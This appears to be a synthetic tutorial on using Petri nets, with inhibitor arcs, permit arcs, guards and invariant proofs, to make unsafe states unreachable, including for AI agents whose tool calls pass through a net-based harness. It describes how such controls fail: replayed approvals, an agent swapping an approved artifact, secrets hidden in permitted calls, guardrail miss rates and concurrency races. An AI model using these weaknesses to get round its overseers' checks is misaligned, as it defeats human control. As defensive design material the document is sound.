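# Making Unsafe States Unreachable: Guards, Inhibitor Arcs and Petri-Net Supervisors in Automated and AI Systems

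## Petri nets and forbidden states

Engineers can make an automated system safer by making its unsafe states unreachable. They specify which states count as unsafe, then restrict the system's steps so that no permitted sequence leads to one. The approach comes from factory control and from the verification of concurrent software, in which several processes run at once and share resources. Researchers now also apply it to AI agents, which are language models that can use software tools to change files, run programs or deploy code.

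To show that no sequence of steps leads to an unsafe state, an engineer needs a model of the steps, such as a Petri net. A Petri net is a diagram with exact mathematical rules that define which steps are possible in each state and what state each step produces. The question of whether the system can ever reach an unsafe state therefore has a definite answer.

### Safety properties

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided the requirements on a concurrent program into safety properties, which require that something not happen, and liveness properties, which require that something happen. In Lamport's example of two processes sharing a message buffer, the producer must never put a message into a full buffer, and the consumer must never take one from an empty buffer. Owicki and Lamport, in *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs* (1982), gave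 the usual slogan for safety, "something bad never happens", and explained it as the program never entering an unacceptable state. One of their examples is mutual exclusion, the rule that two processes must never run certain sections of code at the same time.

The slogan leaves open what counts as a bad thing. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states and defines a safety property as one where every execution that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. The violation therefore occurs at an identifiable step. A liveness property, such as "every request eventually gets an answer", can be satisfied after any finite beginning, since the answer may still come.

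This difference limits what a mechanism that blocks steps can do. Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that mechanisms such as firewalls and reference monitors, which watch a system's steps and stop the system when it is about to break a rule, can enforce only safety properties. They cannot enforce the rule that no user is forever denied a resource, because at any given moment the user might still get it later. Removing executions never breaks a safety property, so a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. Designers therefore usually also require a system to be nonblocking, meaning that it can still finish its task from every state it reaches.

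Some safety rules depend on past events as well as the present. One of Schneider's examples is a policy that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. To apply this rule, the system only has to remember whether a file has been read. Once the state includes that fact, the current state is enough to determine whether the program may send a message. Petri nets are convenient here because they record such facts in the same form as the rest of the state.

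### Places, transitions and tokens

Carl Adam Petri introduced the notions of place and transition in a dissertation on communication with automata, which he defended in 1962. Brauer and Reisig's *Carl Adam Petri and "Petri Nets"* dates nets in their present form to a 1965 talk. But Academia Europaea's biographical page, *Carl Adam Petri*, dates the invention to August 1939, when Petri was 13 and wanted a way to describe chemical processes.

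A Petri net has two kinds of nodes, places and transitions, connected by arcs that run from a place to a transition or the reverse. Places hold tokens. In Murata's widely used tutorial, *Petri Nets* (1989), a token can mean that a condition is true, or several tokens can represent that many units of a resource. A transition represents an event and fires when the event occurs, removing tokens from its input places and adding tokens to its output places. These tokens are unrelated to the units of text that language models process. Gu and Zhu, who place a net between a language model and its tools in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026), call them "marks" to avoid confusion. In their net, a mark can be a human approval or a unit of budget.

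Formally, a net N consists of a finite set P of places, a finite set T of transitions, and two tables of non-negative whole numbers, Pre and Post. Pre(p, t) is the number of tokens transition t takes from place p, and Post(p, t) is the number it puts there. These numbers are the arc weights, and a weight of zero means there is no arc. The state of the net is a marking M, which gives the number of tokens in each place. The initial marking is M₀.

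Two rules govern all behaviour. The enabling rule is that t may fire at M only if the marking covers the input weights:

M ≥ Pre(·, t)

The dot stands for all places at once, so the inequality must hold place by place. The update rule gives the marking after the firing:

M′ = M + C(·, t), where C = Post − Pre

The incidence matrix C has a row for each place and a column for each transition. The column for a transition t lists the net change t makes to the number of tokens in each place.

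Murata illustrates the rules with the reaction that turns two units of hydrogen and one of oxygen into two of water. The marking lists hydrogen, oxygen and water in that order, so two units each of hydrogen and oxygen give M = (2, 2, 0). The transition's input weights are (2, 1, 0). M covers these, so the transition is enabled. Its column in C is (−2, −1, +2), so firing it gives (0, 1, 2). It cannot fire again because no hydrogen remains.

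An enabled transition need not fire, and when several are enabled, the rules leave their order open by design. Owicki and Lamport similarly treat concurrent programs as arbitrary interleavings of indivisible steps and assume nothing about the processes' relative speeds. A safety property proved for every interleaving therefore holds for any order the real scheduler produces, provided that the model includes every real run.

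The reachable set R(N, M₀) contains every marking that a finite, possibly empty, sequence of firings can produce from M₀. *Symbolic and Structural Model-Checking* (2020) defines it equivalently as the smallest set that contains M₀ and the result of firing any transition enabled at any marking in the set. One can therefore compute the set by starting with M₀, adding the results of all enabled firings, and repeating until no new markings appear. The procedure ends if the reachable set is finite, which is true exactly when the net is bounded, meaning that there is a limit on how many tokens each place can ever hold.

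In Murata's tutorial, as in much of the Petri-net literature, a "safe" net is one in which no place ever holds more than one token. That is a particular safety property, and it need not have anything to do with danger. In a later note on *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport says he took both "safety" and "liveness" from Petri nets, where their formal meanings are very different. In what follows, "safe" means that the system never enters a state its designers have ruled out, as in Lamport's safety properties.

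### The aim, stated formally

Let B be the set of forbidden markings, those that represent unsafe states. The system is safe if no forbidden marking is reachable:

R(N, M₀) ∩ B = ∅

Gu and Zhu apply this condition to the net as restricted by their control software. Basir (2026), in *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability*, proposes the same condition as a definition of responsible execution for AI systems in general. A map assigns to each marking the state of the world it represents, and B is the set of markings whose states lie outside the region that society accepts. The map is easy to write down for a database or a machine tool. Basir also wants B to cover loss of legitimacy and erosion of oversight, for which the map is much harder to write. Someone has to decide which token counts amount to an erosion of oversight before the condition can be applied.

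A forbidden marking is reachable if any sequence of firings leads to it, however unlikely that sequence is and however many test runs have passed without it. A safe system can still have forbidden markings, as long as no sequence of firings reaches them. *Asynchronous Multi-Agent Systems with Petri nets* (Adobbati and Mikulski, 2025) discusses two trains that share a tunnel. Each train is waiting, in the tunnel or away from it, and a controller shows green or gives the tunnel to one train or the other. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, and in three of them both trains are in the tunnel. No run reaches those three, because the trains and the controller must take certain steps jointly.

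### Two agents and a backup

The running example is a smaller system in which agents A and B write to a database and a backup program copies it. The two agents may write at the same time, but the backup must not run while either is writing, because it could copy a half-finished change.

Each of the three components is on or off, and each has a start transition and a stop transition. In the net, a component has two places, "on" and "off", which share one token. Starting A moves its token from "A off" to "A on", and stopping A moves it back. Without the "off" place, "start A" would have no input place, so it would always be enabled and could add a second and a third token to "A on". Murata calls the "off" place a complementary place. The token counts of the two places always add up to the capacity, which is one here.

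Three numbers describe the whole state, because each "off" count is one minus the corresponding "on" count. A marking has the form (A, B, backup), with 1 for on and 0 for off, and the system starts at (0,0,0). These are the rows of the incidence matrix for the three "on" places; the rows for the "off" places have the opposite signs.

| Place | start A | stop A | start B | stop B | start backup | stop backup |
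|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A on | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B on | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| backup on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 |

No arc yet connects one component to another, so each can switch on and off whatever the others are doing. All 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 markings are reachable, and three of them are forbidden:

- (1,0,1): A writes during the backup.
- (0,1,1): B writes during the backup.
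- (1,1,1): both write during the backup.

Two firings are enough to reach the first. At (0,0,0), "start A" is enabled, and adding its column gives (1,0,0). At (1,0,0), "start backup" is enabled as well, because its only input place is "backup off", which still holds a token. Adding its column gives (1,0,1):

(0,0,0) → start A → (1,0,0) → start backup → (1,0,1)

Agents are supposed to write and backups are supposed to run, but the combination is unsafe. A net can forbid that combination, whereas an output filter classifies a single output, such as a message or a proposed command, by its content. Even a filter that classified content perfectly would fail on the backup, because the command "start backup" is word for word the same at (0,0,0), where it is harmless, and at (1,0,0), where it is not. Filters can also misclassify content, and *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for these guardrail models,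 measures both the unsafe content they miss and the safe content they block. The error rates can be low. In one test, *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), a tuned guardrail, missed 6 of 369 violations and blocked 1 of 238 harmless items. Even so, at that miss rate an attacker with 43 independent attempts would have a better than even chance of getting one through. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) also objects that a filter's rules must anticipate every possible violation. That objection applies in part to nets, since a designer who leaves a marking off the forbidden list gets no protection from it, but three bad states are easier to list than all the routes that lead to them. Nets also have a weakness that filters lack. As Gu and Zhu point out about their own system, a permitted tool call may carry a secret in its arguments, and a net that tracks only which actions have occurred will let it pass.

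The restrictions needed for the backup follow from the reachable set. Each of the eight markings enables three transitions, one for each component, which makes 24 possible firings. Five of these lead from a permitted marking to a forbidden one: "start backup" at (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (1,1,0), and "start A" and "start B" at (0,0,1). The last two are easy to overlook. A rule that only made the backup wait for the agents would still allow them, so an agent could begin to write during a backup. The net has to prevent all five, for instance with inhibitor arcs, which block a transition while a given place holds a token.

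## Guards, permit arcs and inhibitor arcs

Each of the five firings that the backup net must prevent would start one component while another that must not run at the same time is already on. To prevent them, the net must require certain places to be empty. An ordinary arc from such a place cannot express that requirement, because the enabling rule M ≥ Pre(·, t) can only require tokens to be present.

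### Inhibitor arcs

An inhibitor arc runs from a place to a transition and lets the transition fire only if the place is empty. Amrane, Bazille and colleagues (2025), in *Petri Nets and Higher-Dimensional Automata*, give the enabling rule for a transition t as two conditions:

M ≥ Pre(·, t), and M(p) = 0 for every inhibitor place p of t

A weighted inhibitor arc relaxes the condition M(p) = 0 to M(p) < w, so it blocks transition t only when place p holds w or more tokens. Inhibitor arcs affect when t may fire, but they move no tokens, so the incidence matrix and the effect of firing t stay the same.

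In *Reduction Rules for Reset/Inhibitor Nets*, Verbeek, Wynn and colleagues (2009) use these arcs to model blocking in business processes. In their model of an Australian visa application, notice of a change in the applicant's circumstances blocks the ordinary decision step, so the case officer has to take the change into account.

The backup example needs four inhibitor arcs. Two run from "A on" and "B on" to "start backup", and two run from "backup on" to "start A" and "start B". Five markings are now reachable from (0,0,0):

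| Marking (A, B, backup) | Enabled | Blocked by an inhibitor arc |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | start A, start B, start backup | none |
| (1,0,0) | stop A, start B | start backup |
| (0,1,0) | start A, stop B | start backup |
| (1,1,0) | stop A, stop B | start backup |
| (0,0,1) | stop backup | start A, start B |

None of them is forbidden. The right-hand column lists exactly the five dangerous firings and the middle column lists all ten safe ones, so the arcs block no firing that the designer wanted to allow.

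They also do not guarantee that the backup ever runs. If each agent always starts its next write before the other finishes, the net moves between (1,0,0), (1,1,0) and (0,1,0) forever, and "start backup" never becomes enabled. This is a liveness failure, which the safety rule permits. A designer can deal with it by adding a place "backup requested", with inhibitor arcs to both agents' starts, and letting "start backup" remove its token. The backup then waits only for writes already under way, though it still depends on the agents to finish them.

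### Permit arcs

A permit arc makes the opposite test. It lets a transition fire only if a place holds at least w tokens, and it consumes none of them. *Encoding Petri Nets in Answer Set Programming for Simulation Based Reasoning* (2013) combines the three kinds of arc in one enabling rule, under which t may fire at M if all of these hold:

- M(p) ≥ Pre(p, t) for every input place p
- M(p) = 0 for every inhibitor place p
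- M(p) ≥ w(p, t) for every permit place p, where w(p, t) is the weight of the permit arc

The paper's example comes from cell biology. The enzyme ATP synthase becomes active only at a high concentration of hydrogen ions, but the reaction uses up fewer ions than must be present. An ordinary arc has one weight for both the amount required and the amount consumed. Adding a permit arc lets the modeller set them separately.

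Definitions differ on this combination. If a transition consumes two tokens from a place and also has a permit arc of weight five from it, five tokens are enough under the rule above. Christensen and Hansen, in *Coloured Petri Nets Extended with Place Capacities, Test Arcs and Inhibitor Arcs*, apply the test to the tokens that remain after consumption, so their rule requires seven. *Modelling Mutual Exclusion in a Process Algebra with Time-outs* (2021) does not allow both arcs between the same place and transition. Anyone who moves a net from one analysis tool to another should check which definition each tool follows.

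Ordinary arcs can imitate a permit arc by forming a self-loop, in which the transition takes w tokens and puts the same number back. As long as transitions fire one at a time, the permit arc and the self-loop allow the same firings and produce the same markings. They differ when transitions fire together. Christensen and Hansen describe a database that many users may read at once but only one may update. If a single token represents the database and each read takes and returns it, two reads cannot happen simultaneously. With permit arcs, the readers share the token, while an update still takes it through an ordinary arc and so excludes them. Giving each reader a copy of the token would also allow simultaneous reads, but the model would then have a fixed limit on readers, and every update would have to change all the copies.

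### Spent and tested approvals

Whether a transition consumes a token or only tests for it can decide whether a safety rule works. Gu and Zhu show this with a human approval. Their net has a place "approved", a transition "approve" that puts a token there, and a transition "execute" that needs one. The modeller chooses whether "execute" spends the token or tests it. After a single approval, the two choices give different token counts:

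| Event | Tokens in "approved" if spent | Tokens in "approved" if tested |
|---|---|---|
| (initial marking) | 0 | 0 |
| approve | 1 | 1 |
| execute | 0 | 1 |
| execute again | refused | 1 |

A tested approval authorises any number of executions. A spent approval authorises one. The reason is visible in the incidence matrix. If "execute" spends the token, its entry in the row for "approved" is −1, and after any sequence of firings

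M(approved) = M₀(approved) + (number of approvals) − (number of executions)

Token counts cannot be negative, so with no tokens at the start, executions can never outnumber approvals. Monitor places enforce counting rules of this kind. If "execute" tests the token without consuming it, its entry in the matrix is 0, the last term disappears, and nothing limits the number of executions.

Much ordinary software only checks that an approval exists, when it should also consume the approval. A database field set to "approved: yes" keeps that value after the action has run. Gu and Zhu point out that replaying an old approval exploits this.

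Consuming a token is not always right either. The condition "releases are not frozen" should hold at each release, but a release should not consume its token, because the next legitimate release would then be blocked. The token should stay until some other event, such as an incident that freezes releases, removes it. The modeller therefore has to decide for every precondition whether the action consumes it, and cannot detect a wrong choice from the mathematics of the net.

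### Guards on token values

Consuming an approval each time an agent acts limits how often the agent can act, but does not tie the approval to a specific action. If a reviewer approves one software release by issuing a plain token, the agent can use that token for a different release.

Coloured Petri nets give each token a value, known as its colour. A transition has variables, and a binding assigns a value to each of them. The transition's guard is a true-or-false condition on these variables. The transition can fire in a given binding only if tokens with the required values are present and the guard is true.

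In Gu and Zhu's net, the colour of an approval is the digest of the artifact that the reviewer approved. The artifact may be a file or a finished build of a program, and its digest is a short string computed from its contents with a cryptographic hash function. Any change to the contents gives, for practical purposes, a different digest. When the agent proposes to execute an artifact, the trusted software between the agent and its tools computes the digest y of that artifact. If x is the digest on the approval token, the guard of "execute" is

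x = y

An agent fails this check if it obtains approval for a harmless release and then substitutes another, or if it edits even a single line after the review. The trusted software has to compute y itself, because an agent that could supply y would give the digest of the approved release.

The guard compares two strings and does not check whether the release is good. Gu and Zhu acknowledge that the agent can execute a malicious release if the reviewer approves it.

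A coloured net with finitely many colours unfolds into an ordinary one. Each pair of a place and a colour becomes a place, and each binding that satisfies a transition's guard becomes a transition. With three artifacts, "approved" becomes three places. "Execute" has 3 × 3 = 9 bindings, one for each combination of approval and artifact, but only the three that match satisfy the guard and become transitions. No transition can use the approval for one artifact to execute another, so the matching rule is now part of the net's structure, and the limit of one execution per approval holds for each artifact separately.

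Unfolding can make a net very large. A transition can have as many bindings as there are combinations of values for its variables, so five variables with ten values each give up to 100,000 bindings. The requirement of finitely many colours also restricts what a token can carry. There is no practical limit on the number of possible email texts, and Gu and Zhu suggest recording only the email's class.

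### Capacities and complementary places

A place's capacity is the largest number of tokens it may hold. Christensen and Hansen let a transition add tokens to a place p with capacity k only if

M(p) + Post(p, t) ≤ k

The formula seems too strict because it does not subtract the tokens that t removes from p. If t takes one token from a full place and returns it, the place never exceeds its capacity, but the formula still blocks the firing. A transition that only tests a full place through a self-loop would therefore never fire.

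Christensen and Hansen accept this to keep what they call the diamond rule. If several transitions can fire together, they should also be able to fire one after another, in any order, with the same result. In their example, a place with capacity 1 holds one token, transition A adds a token and transition B removes one. A rule that subtracted the removed token first would let A and B fire together, although A cannot fire before B.

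A complementary place, such as "A off" for "A on", enforces a capacity with ordinary arcs. For a place p with capacity k, the complementary place p′ holds the free space. It starts with k − M₀(p) tokens. Every transition that adds tokens to p takes the same number from p′, and every transition that removes tokens from p adds them to p′. The sum therefore stays constant:

M(p) + M(p′) = k

When p is full, p′ is empty, and a transition that would add to p finds no token to take from p′.

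Complementary places also make it possible to replace inhibitor arcs, because "p is empty" and "p′ is full" are the same condition:

M(p) = 0 exactly when M(p′) = k

A permit arc of weight k from p′ can thus replace an inhibitor arc from p. In the backup example, the inhibitor arc from "A on" to "start backup" becomes a permit arc of weight 1 from "A off", and the other three arcs change in the same way. For a weighted inhibitor arc, which requires M(p) < w, the permit arc has weight k − w + 1. Suppose up to three agents can write at once, so that "writing" has a complementary place "free slots" with three tokens at the start. If the backup can start only when no agent is writing, it needs a permit arc of weight 3 from "free slots". If it can also start while one agent is writing, then w = 2, and a permit arc of weight 2 is enough.

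Christensen and Hansen prove that this replacement preserves the net's behaviour, including which transitions can fire together under their step rule. It also requires little redesign. Adobbati and Mikulski note that in nets where each place holds at most one token, one can always add complementary places without changing the graph of reachable markings.

The replacement requires a limit k on the number of tokens in p, because k determines how many tokens p′ starts with. Christensen and Hansen therefore allow inhibitor arcs only from places with a capacity. On unbounded places, inhibitor arcs add enough computing power to make reachability undecidable in general. Most safety rules for machines and software agents concern places with an obvious limit, such as a lock or a fixed number of slots, so a designer can usually draw inhibitor arcs for readability and still analyse an ordinary net.

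*Extending coloured petri nets* (Billington, 1988) describes an earlier conversion that uses a self-loop on the complementary place instead of a permit arc. Christensen and Hansen object that it preserves behaviour only when transitions fire one at a time. In the backup example, "start A" and "start B" would each have to take the only token in "backup off" and put it back, so the two agents could not start at the same instant, even though no rule forbids them from doing so.

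### Transitions that fire together

The table of five reachable markings assumes that transitions fire one at a time. Suppose instead that agent A and the backup program run on separate machines, and that each machine checks the inhibitor arcs before starting its own component. If both machines check while the system is at (0,0,0), A's machine sees that "backup on" is empty, and the backup's machine sees that "A on" and "B on" are empty. Both checks are correct, but both components then start and the system reaches the forbidden marking (1,0,1), an error programmers call a race.

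To describe it exactly, one needs a rule for steps, where a step is a collection U of transitions that fire together. Amrane and colleagues list three conditions that a step may have to meet at a marking M:

1. M contains enough tokens for all the transitions in U at once.
2. Every inhibitor place of every transition in U is empty at M.
3. No transition in U puts a token into an inhibitor place of another transition in U.

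Under a-priori semantics, only conditions 1 and 2 apply. A-posteriori semantics adds condition 3 and is therefore stricter. The names refer to when the inhibitor places must be empty. Under the a-priori rule, they must be empty before the step. The a-posteriori rule also takes into account the tokens the step produces.

The step {start A, start backup} at (0,0,0) meets conditions 1 and 2. It fails condition 3 because "start A" puts a token into "A on", an inhibitor place of "start backup", but the a-priori rule still lets it fire. The rule also lets the backup start together with B, or with both agents. These three steps lead to (1,0,1), (0,1,1) and (1,1,1), so all eight markings are reachable again and the four inhibitor arcs no longer keep the system safe.

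The a-posteriori rule excludes all three steps but still allows the agents to start together, because neither agent's start puts a token into a place that inhibits the other's start. It also satisfies the diamond rule. Any permitted step can be split into single firings, so firing transitions together cannot reach a marking that firing them singly would miss. The reachable set still has five markings. Amrane and colleagues give a small net with the same structure as this race, in which two transitions each have an inhibitor arc from the place the other fills. The marking with both places full is reachable only under the a-priori rule.

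The stricter semantics also has more than one version. Amrane and colleagues ignore a transition's own output in condition 3, unless the transition occurs twice in the same step. Christensen and Hansen count every token that the step produces, so a transition with a zero-testing inhibitor arc from its own output place can never fire. If a designer draws such an arc to keep a job from starting twice, the job will never start under their rule.

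A reasonable argument for the a-priori rule, as Amrane and colleagues put it, is that a transition that is still firing has not yet produced its token, so it should not prevent another from starting. Real actions take time, and the two machines in the example behave this way. Christensen and Hansen reject the rule because it breaks the diamond rule, which they consider essential to understanding how a net behaves. That is a good reason to prefer the a-posteriori rule when designing a formalism, but not when predicting what an existing system will do. If the software can complete both checks before either start takes effect, the a-priori rule describes it correctly, and a proof that assumes single firings does not apply to it.

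Replacing the inhibitor arcs with permit arcs does not necessarily remove the race, because "start backup" then tests the token in "A off" while "start A" takes it. The step rule for permit arcs in *Investigating Reversibility of Steps in Petri Nets* (2021) lets transitions fire together even if they could not fire one after another, so it would allow both starts. *Just Testing* (2022) requires the tokens that a step tests to be present in addition to those it consumes, and Christensen and Hansen's rule has the same effect here. Since "A off" holds only one token, neither rule enables the step. Self-loops also prevent it, because two transitions can never take the same token, but they keep the agents from starting together as well.

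Engineers usually prevent the race in the software that runs the net. Verbeek and colleagues consider only single firings because they assume that a process server will isolate each transition from the others, as a database isolates its transactions. Gu and Zhu likewise require their software to handle one request at a time and to check and fire each transition at the same marking. If requests to start A and the backup arrive together, the software must handle one first. If it starts A first, the marking becomes (1,0,0), and the inhibitor arc from "A on" blocks the backup from starting. The agents can still write at the same time, since only their start requests must be handled one by one.

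## Proving that a forbidden state cannot be reached

Listing the five reachable markings proved that the guarded backup net is safe, provided that the software handles one request at a time. Larger systems have too many markings to list, so engineers also use methods that work with the net's arcs and equations. Some of these methods ignore guards, so they fail to prove that the backup net is safe.

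### Building the reachability graph

Esparza and Nielsen, in *Decidability Issues for Petri Nets* (2024), define the reachability graph as having a node for each reachable marking and an arrow for each firing that leads from one marking to another. A program can build it by recording each firing as an arrow while computing the reachable set.

If the graph contains a forbidden marking, the path to it from M₀ is a counterexample, a sequence of steps that the designer can study to repair the net. If it contains none, the net cannot reach a forbidden state. Guards and inhibitor arcs cause no difficulty, because the program evaluates them at each marking.

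The graph of the guarded backup net has five nodes and ten arrows. Now let n agents share the database. Either the backup runs alone, or it is off and any subset of the agents is writing, so there are 2ⁿ + 1 reachable markings:

| Agents | Transitions in the net | Reachable markings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 10 | 22 | 1,025 |
| 30 | 62 | 1,073,741,825 |
| 60 | 122 | about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ |

A program that explores a million markings per second takes 18 minutes for 30 agents and about 36,500 years for 60. This growth is called state explosion. It depends on how many things can happen independently, so a net's size predicts it poorly. Verbeek and colleagues' visa application net has 54 places and 58 transitions but only 199 reachable markings.

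Much of the explosion comes from recording every order in which independent events can occur. If 60 agents each start once, all orders end in the same marking, but the graph also contains every marking along the way. Giua and Xie (2005), in *Control of Safe Ordinary Petri Nets Using Unfolding*, avoid this by using an unfolding, a net without cycles that contains a separate copy of a transition for each distinct history that can lead to it. The unfolding leaves independent events unordered. If a net can run forever, its unfolding is infinite, but for a net with at most one token per place, a finite initial part represents every reachable marking. They add that the method saves little when a system has few independent events.

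### Nets with no limit on tokens

Suppose a monitoring service can request a backup at any time, and each request adds a token to the place "backup requested". Nothing limits the number of waiting requests, so the reachable set is infinite and the exploration never ends.

In the 1960s, Karp and Miller found a way to handle such nets using monotonicity, the property that extra tokens never disable a transition in an ordinary net. So if a firing sequence leads from a marking M to a larger marking M + L, it can fire again and again, giving M + 2L, M + 3L and so on. Esparza and Nielsen call such a sequence a token generator, and a net is unbounded exactly when it has one.

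The Karp–Miller algorithm builds a finite tree of markings from M₀. Whenever a new marking is larger than an earlier one on the same branch, the algorithm writes ω in the places whose token count has grown. The symbol means "as many tokens as desired", and adding or removing tokens leaves it unchanged. In the example, one request raises the count from 0 to 1, so the algorithm writes ω for "backup requested" instead of exploring 2, 3 or 4 requests separately.

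The tree shows whether the net can reach a marking with at least a given number of tokens in each place, which is called coverability. It can therefore check the backup rule, which forbids every marking with a token in both "backup on" and an agent's "on" place, whatever the other places hold. Checking rules about exact numbers of tokens requires more information than the tree contains. *Property Directed Reachability for Generalized Petri Nets* (Amat, Dal Zilio and Hujsa, 2022) gives a net with a single place that can hold any odd number of tokens but no even number. The tree records ω for this place, so it cannot show that the place is never empty.

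Inhibitor arcs break monotonicity, because an extra token in "A on" disables "start backup". They can also make the tree wrong. If a transition adds a token to a place only when the place is empty, the place never holds more than one token, but the algorithm still writes ω because the count rose from 0 to 1.

### The state equation and its blindness to guards

The state equation replaces exploration with arithmetic. Let y be a vector that gives the number of times each transition fires. Whatever the order of the firings, they lead to the marking

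M = M₀ + C·y

Every reachable marking satisfies this equation for some vector y of non-negative whole numbers. If no forbidden marking does, then none is reachable, and a solver can establish this without visiting any markings. The equation showing that executions cannot outnumber spent approvals is one row of the state equation.

Place invariants follow from the same equation. If a row of weights x satisfies x·C = 0, multiplying both sides by x removes the term with y and leaves

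x·M = x·M₀

For example, the total number of tokens in "A on" and "A off" is constant. The weights are 1 for these two places and 0 elsewhere, and the two places' entries cancel in every column of C.

A marking can satisfy the state equation without being reachable, because the equation does not account for whether there is an order in which the transitions can fire. Giua and Xie therefore call such markings "potentially reachable".

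The guarded backup net shows how serious this gap is. Let "start A" and "start backup" fire once each, and nothing else fire. For the three "on" places, the equation gives

(0,0,0) + (1,0,0) + (0,0,1) = (1,0,1)

The "off" places hold 0, 1 and 0 tokens, so no count is negative. The forbidden marking satisfies the state equation, although the inhibitor arcs make it unreachable.

No method that uses only the matrix C and M₀ can prove the guarded net safe. Inhibitor arcs move no tokens, so the guarded and unguarded nets have the same C and M₀. Any such method must therefore give the same answer for both, and (1,0,1) is reachable in the unguarded net. Place invariants have the same weakness because they depend only on C. Replacing the inhibitor arcs with permit arcs or self-loops does not change C either.

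A tool that relies on the equation will report (1,0,1) as a possible violation. It can then try to replay the two firings, but whichever component starts first blocks the other. The failed replay does not prove safety, because a different vector y might lead to the same marking.

*Symbolic and Structural Model-Checking* describes this limit of the state equation and adds several constraints to it. Under one of them, if a transition fires that tests a place with too few tokens at the start, another transition in y must add the missing tokens. This does not help with the backup, because every "off" place is full at the start. The danger is that "start A" later removes a token that "start backup" requires.

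Another constraint from the same paper, based on traps, does settle the example once permit arcs from the "off" places replace the inhibitor arcs. A trap is a set of places where every transition that takes a token from the set also puts one into it, so a trap that holds a token at the start never becomes empty. If the permit arcs are written as self-loops, "A off" and "backup off" form a trap. "Start A" takes the token from "A off" but returns the one it tests in "backup off". "Start backup" takes the token from "backup off" but returns the one it tests in "A off". "Start B" only tests "backup off". At least one of the two places therefore always holds a token, so A and the backup are never on together. "B off" and "backup off" form a trap for the same reason, and the two traps exclude all three forbidden markings.

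Traps work here because their definition uses Pre and Post separately, while C contains only their difference. A net can have exponentially many traps, so the paper's tool searches only for one that contradicts the violation it is examining.

### An inequality that every step preserves

A more general method is to find a statement about markings and check that no transition can make it false. For the backup net, let

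S = A + B + 2·backup

and consider the inequality S ≤ 2. It holds at the start, where S = 0. It fails at every forbidden marking, since S is 3 at (1,0,1) and (0,1,1), and 4 at (1,1,1). If every firing preserves the inequality, the net is safe.

There are six transitions to check. In each row, assume that S ≤ 2 before the firing:

| Transition | Change in S | Why S ≤ 2 still holds |
|---|---|---|
| stop A | −1 | S decreases |
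| stop B | −1 | S decreases |
| stop backup | −2 | S decreases |
| start A | +1 | The guard requires backup = 0, and A = 0 because "A off" holds a token. So S = B ≤ 1 before, and S ≤ 2 after. |
| start B | +1 | The guard requires backup = 0, and B = 0 because "B off" holds a token. So S = A ≤ 1 before, and S ≤ 2 after. |
| start backup | +2 | The guard requires A = B = 0, and backup = 0 because "backup off" holds a token. So S = 0 before, and S = 2 after. |

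The last three rows depend on the guards. Without them, "start A" could fire at (0,0,1) and raise S from 2 to 3.

The check for "start A" also uses B ≤ 1, which follows from the place invariant for B but not from S ≤ 2. At a marking with A = 0, B = 2 and no backup, S is 2, and "start A" would raise it to 3. The net never reaches such a marking, but a solver given only S ≤ 2 cannot exclude it. The complete proof therefore combines S ≤ 2 with the place invariants for the three components.

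A statement that holds at M₀ and that every firing preserves is an inductive invariant. The preservation check covers every marking that satisfies the statement, reachable or not, so it requires no knowledge of the reachable set. Amat and colleagues hand the work to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas with arithmetic in them have a solution. To prove a safety rule F with a candidate invariant R, the solver has to confirm three things:

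1. R is true at M₀.
2. No firing leads from a marking where R is true to one where R is false.
3. No marking satisfies R and violates F.

The formula for a firing includes the enabling conditions, so the proof takes guards and inhibitor arcs into account. For n agents, the inequality becomes A₁ + … + Aₙ + n·backup ≤ n, and the argument for each transition stays the same. With sixty agents, the proof requires 122 transition checks, whereas the reachability graph would have more than 10¹⁸ markings.

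Finding R is the difficult part. Amat and colleagues adapt property-directed reachability (PDR), which keeps a series of formulas F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on. Each Fᵢ is true of every marking reachable in at most i firings and false of every forbidden marking. The solver looks for a marking that satisfies the latest formula and is one firing away from a forbidden marking. If PDR can trace that marking back to M₀, it has found a counterexample. Otherwise it adds a condition that excludes the marking and, if possible, many similar ones. When two successive formulas become identical, that formula is an inductive invariant and the proof is complete.

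PDR always finishes on bounded nets (Amat, Berthomieu and Dal Zilio, 2021, *A Polyhedral Abstraction for Petri nets and its Application to SMT-Based Model Checking*). On unbounded nets it may run forever, but it can prove some rules that the state equation cannot. Amat and colleagues give a small unbounded net with two such rules, which the established tools LoLA and Tapaal could not prove at the time.

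Leroux proved that whenever a marking of an ordinary net is unreachable, some inductive invariant expressible in linear arithmetic excludes it. Guttenberg, Czerwiński and Lasota explain in *Reachability and Related Problems in Vector Addition Systems with Nested Zero Tests* (2025) that this gives a very simple algorithm for reachability. One search tries all firing sequences while another tries all candidate invariants, and one of them must eventually succeed, though the theorem gives no bound on how long that will take.

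### Shrinking the net first

Any of these methods works faster on a smaller net. A structural reduction removes or merges parts of the net without changing the answer to the question being checked. *Symbolic and Structural Model-Checking* lists 22 reduction rules. One removes a place that never blocks a transition on its own, because whenever it is short of tokens, another place is too. Another traces backwards from the places in the safety rule to everything that can influence them, and discards the rest.

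Reductions that are correct for ordinary nets can give wrong answers when there are inhibitor arcs. A classical rule merges two transitions that always follow each other, along with the place between them. Suppose that agent A starts in two steps. "Prepare A" checks that the backup is off and moves A's token to "A preparing", and "begin A" then moves the token to "A on". As before, only a token in "A on" or "B on" blocks the backup. Merging the two steps gives back the original "start A", and the reduced net is safe. The two-step net is not:

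prepare A → start backup → begin A

Verbeek and colleagues exclude this merger by requiring the intermediate place and the output places of the second transition to inhibit the same transitions. Here, "A on" inhibits "start backup" but "A preparing" does not. They designed their rules to preserve liveness and boundedness, so a designer proving that a particular marking is unreachable has to check that a rule also preserves unreachability.

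### How hard the problem can be

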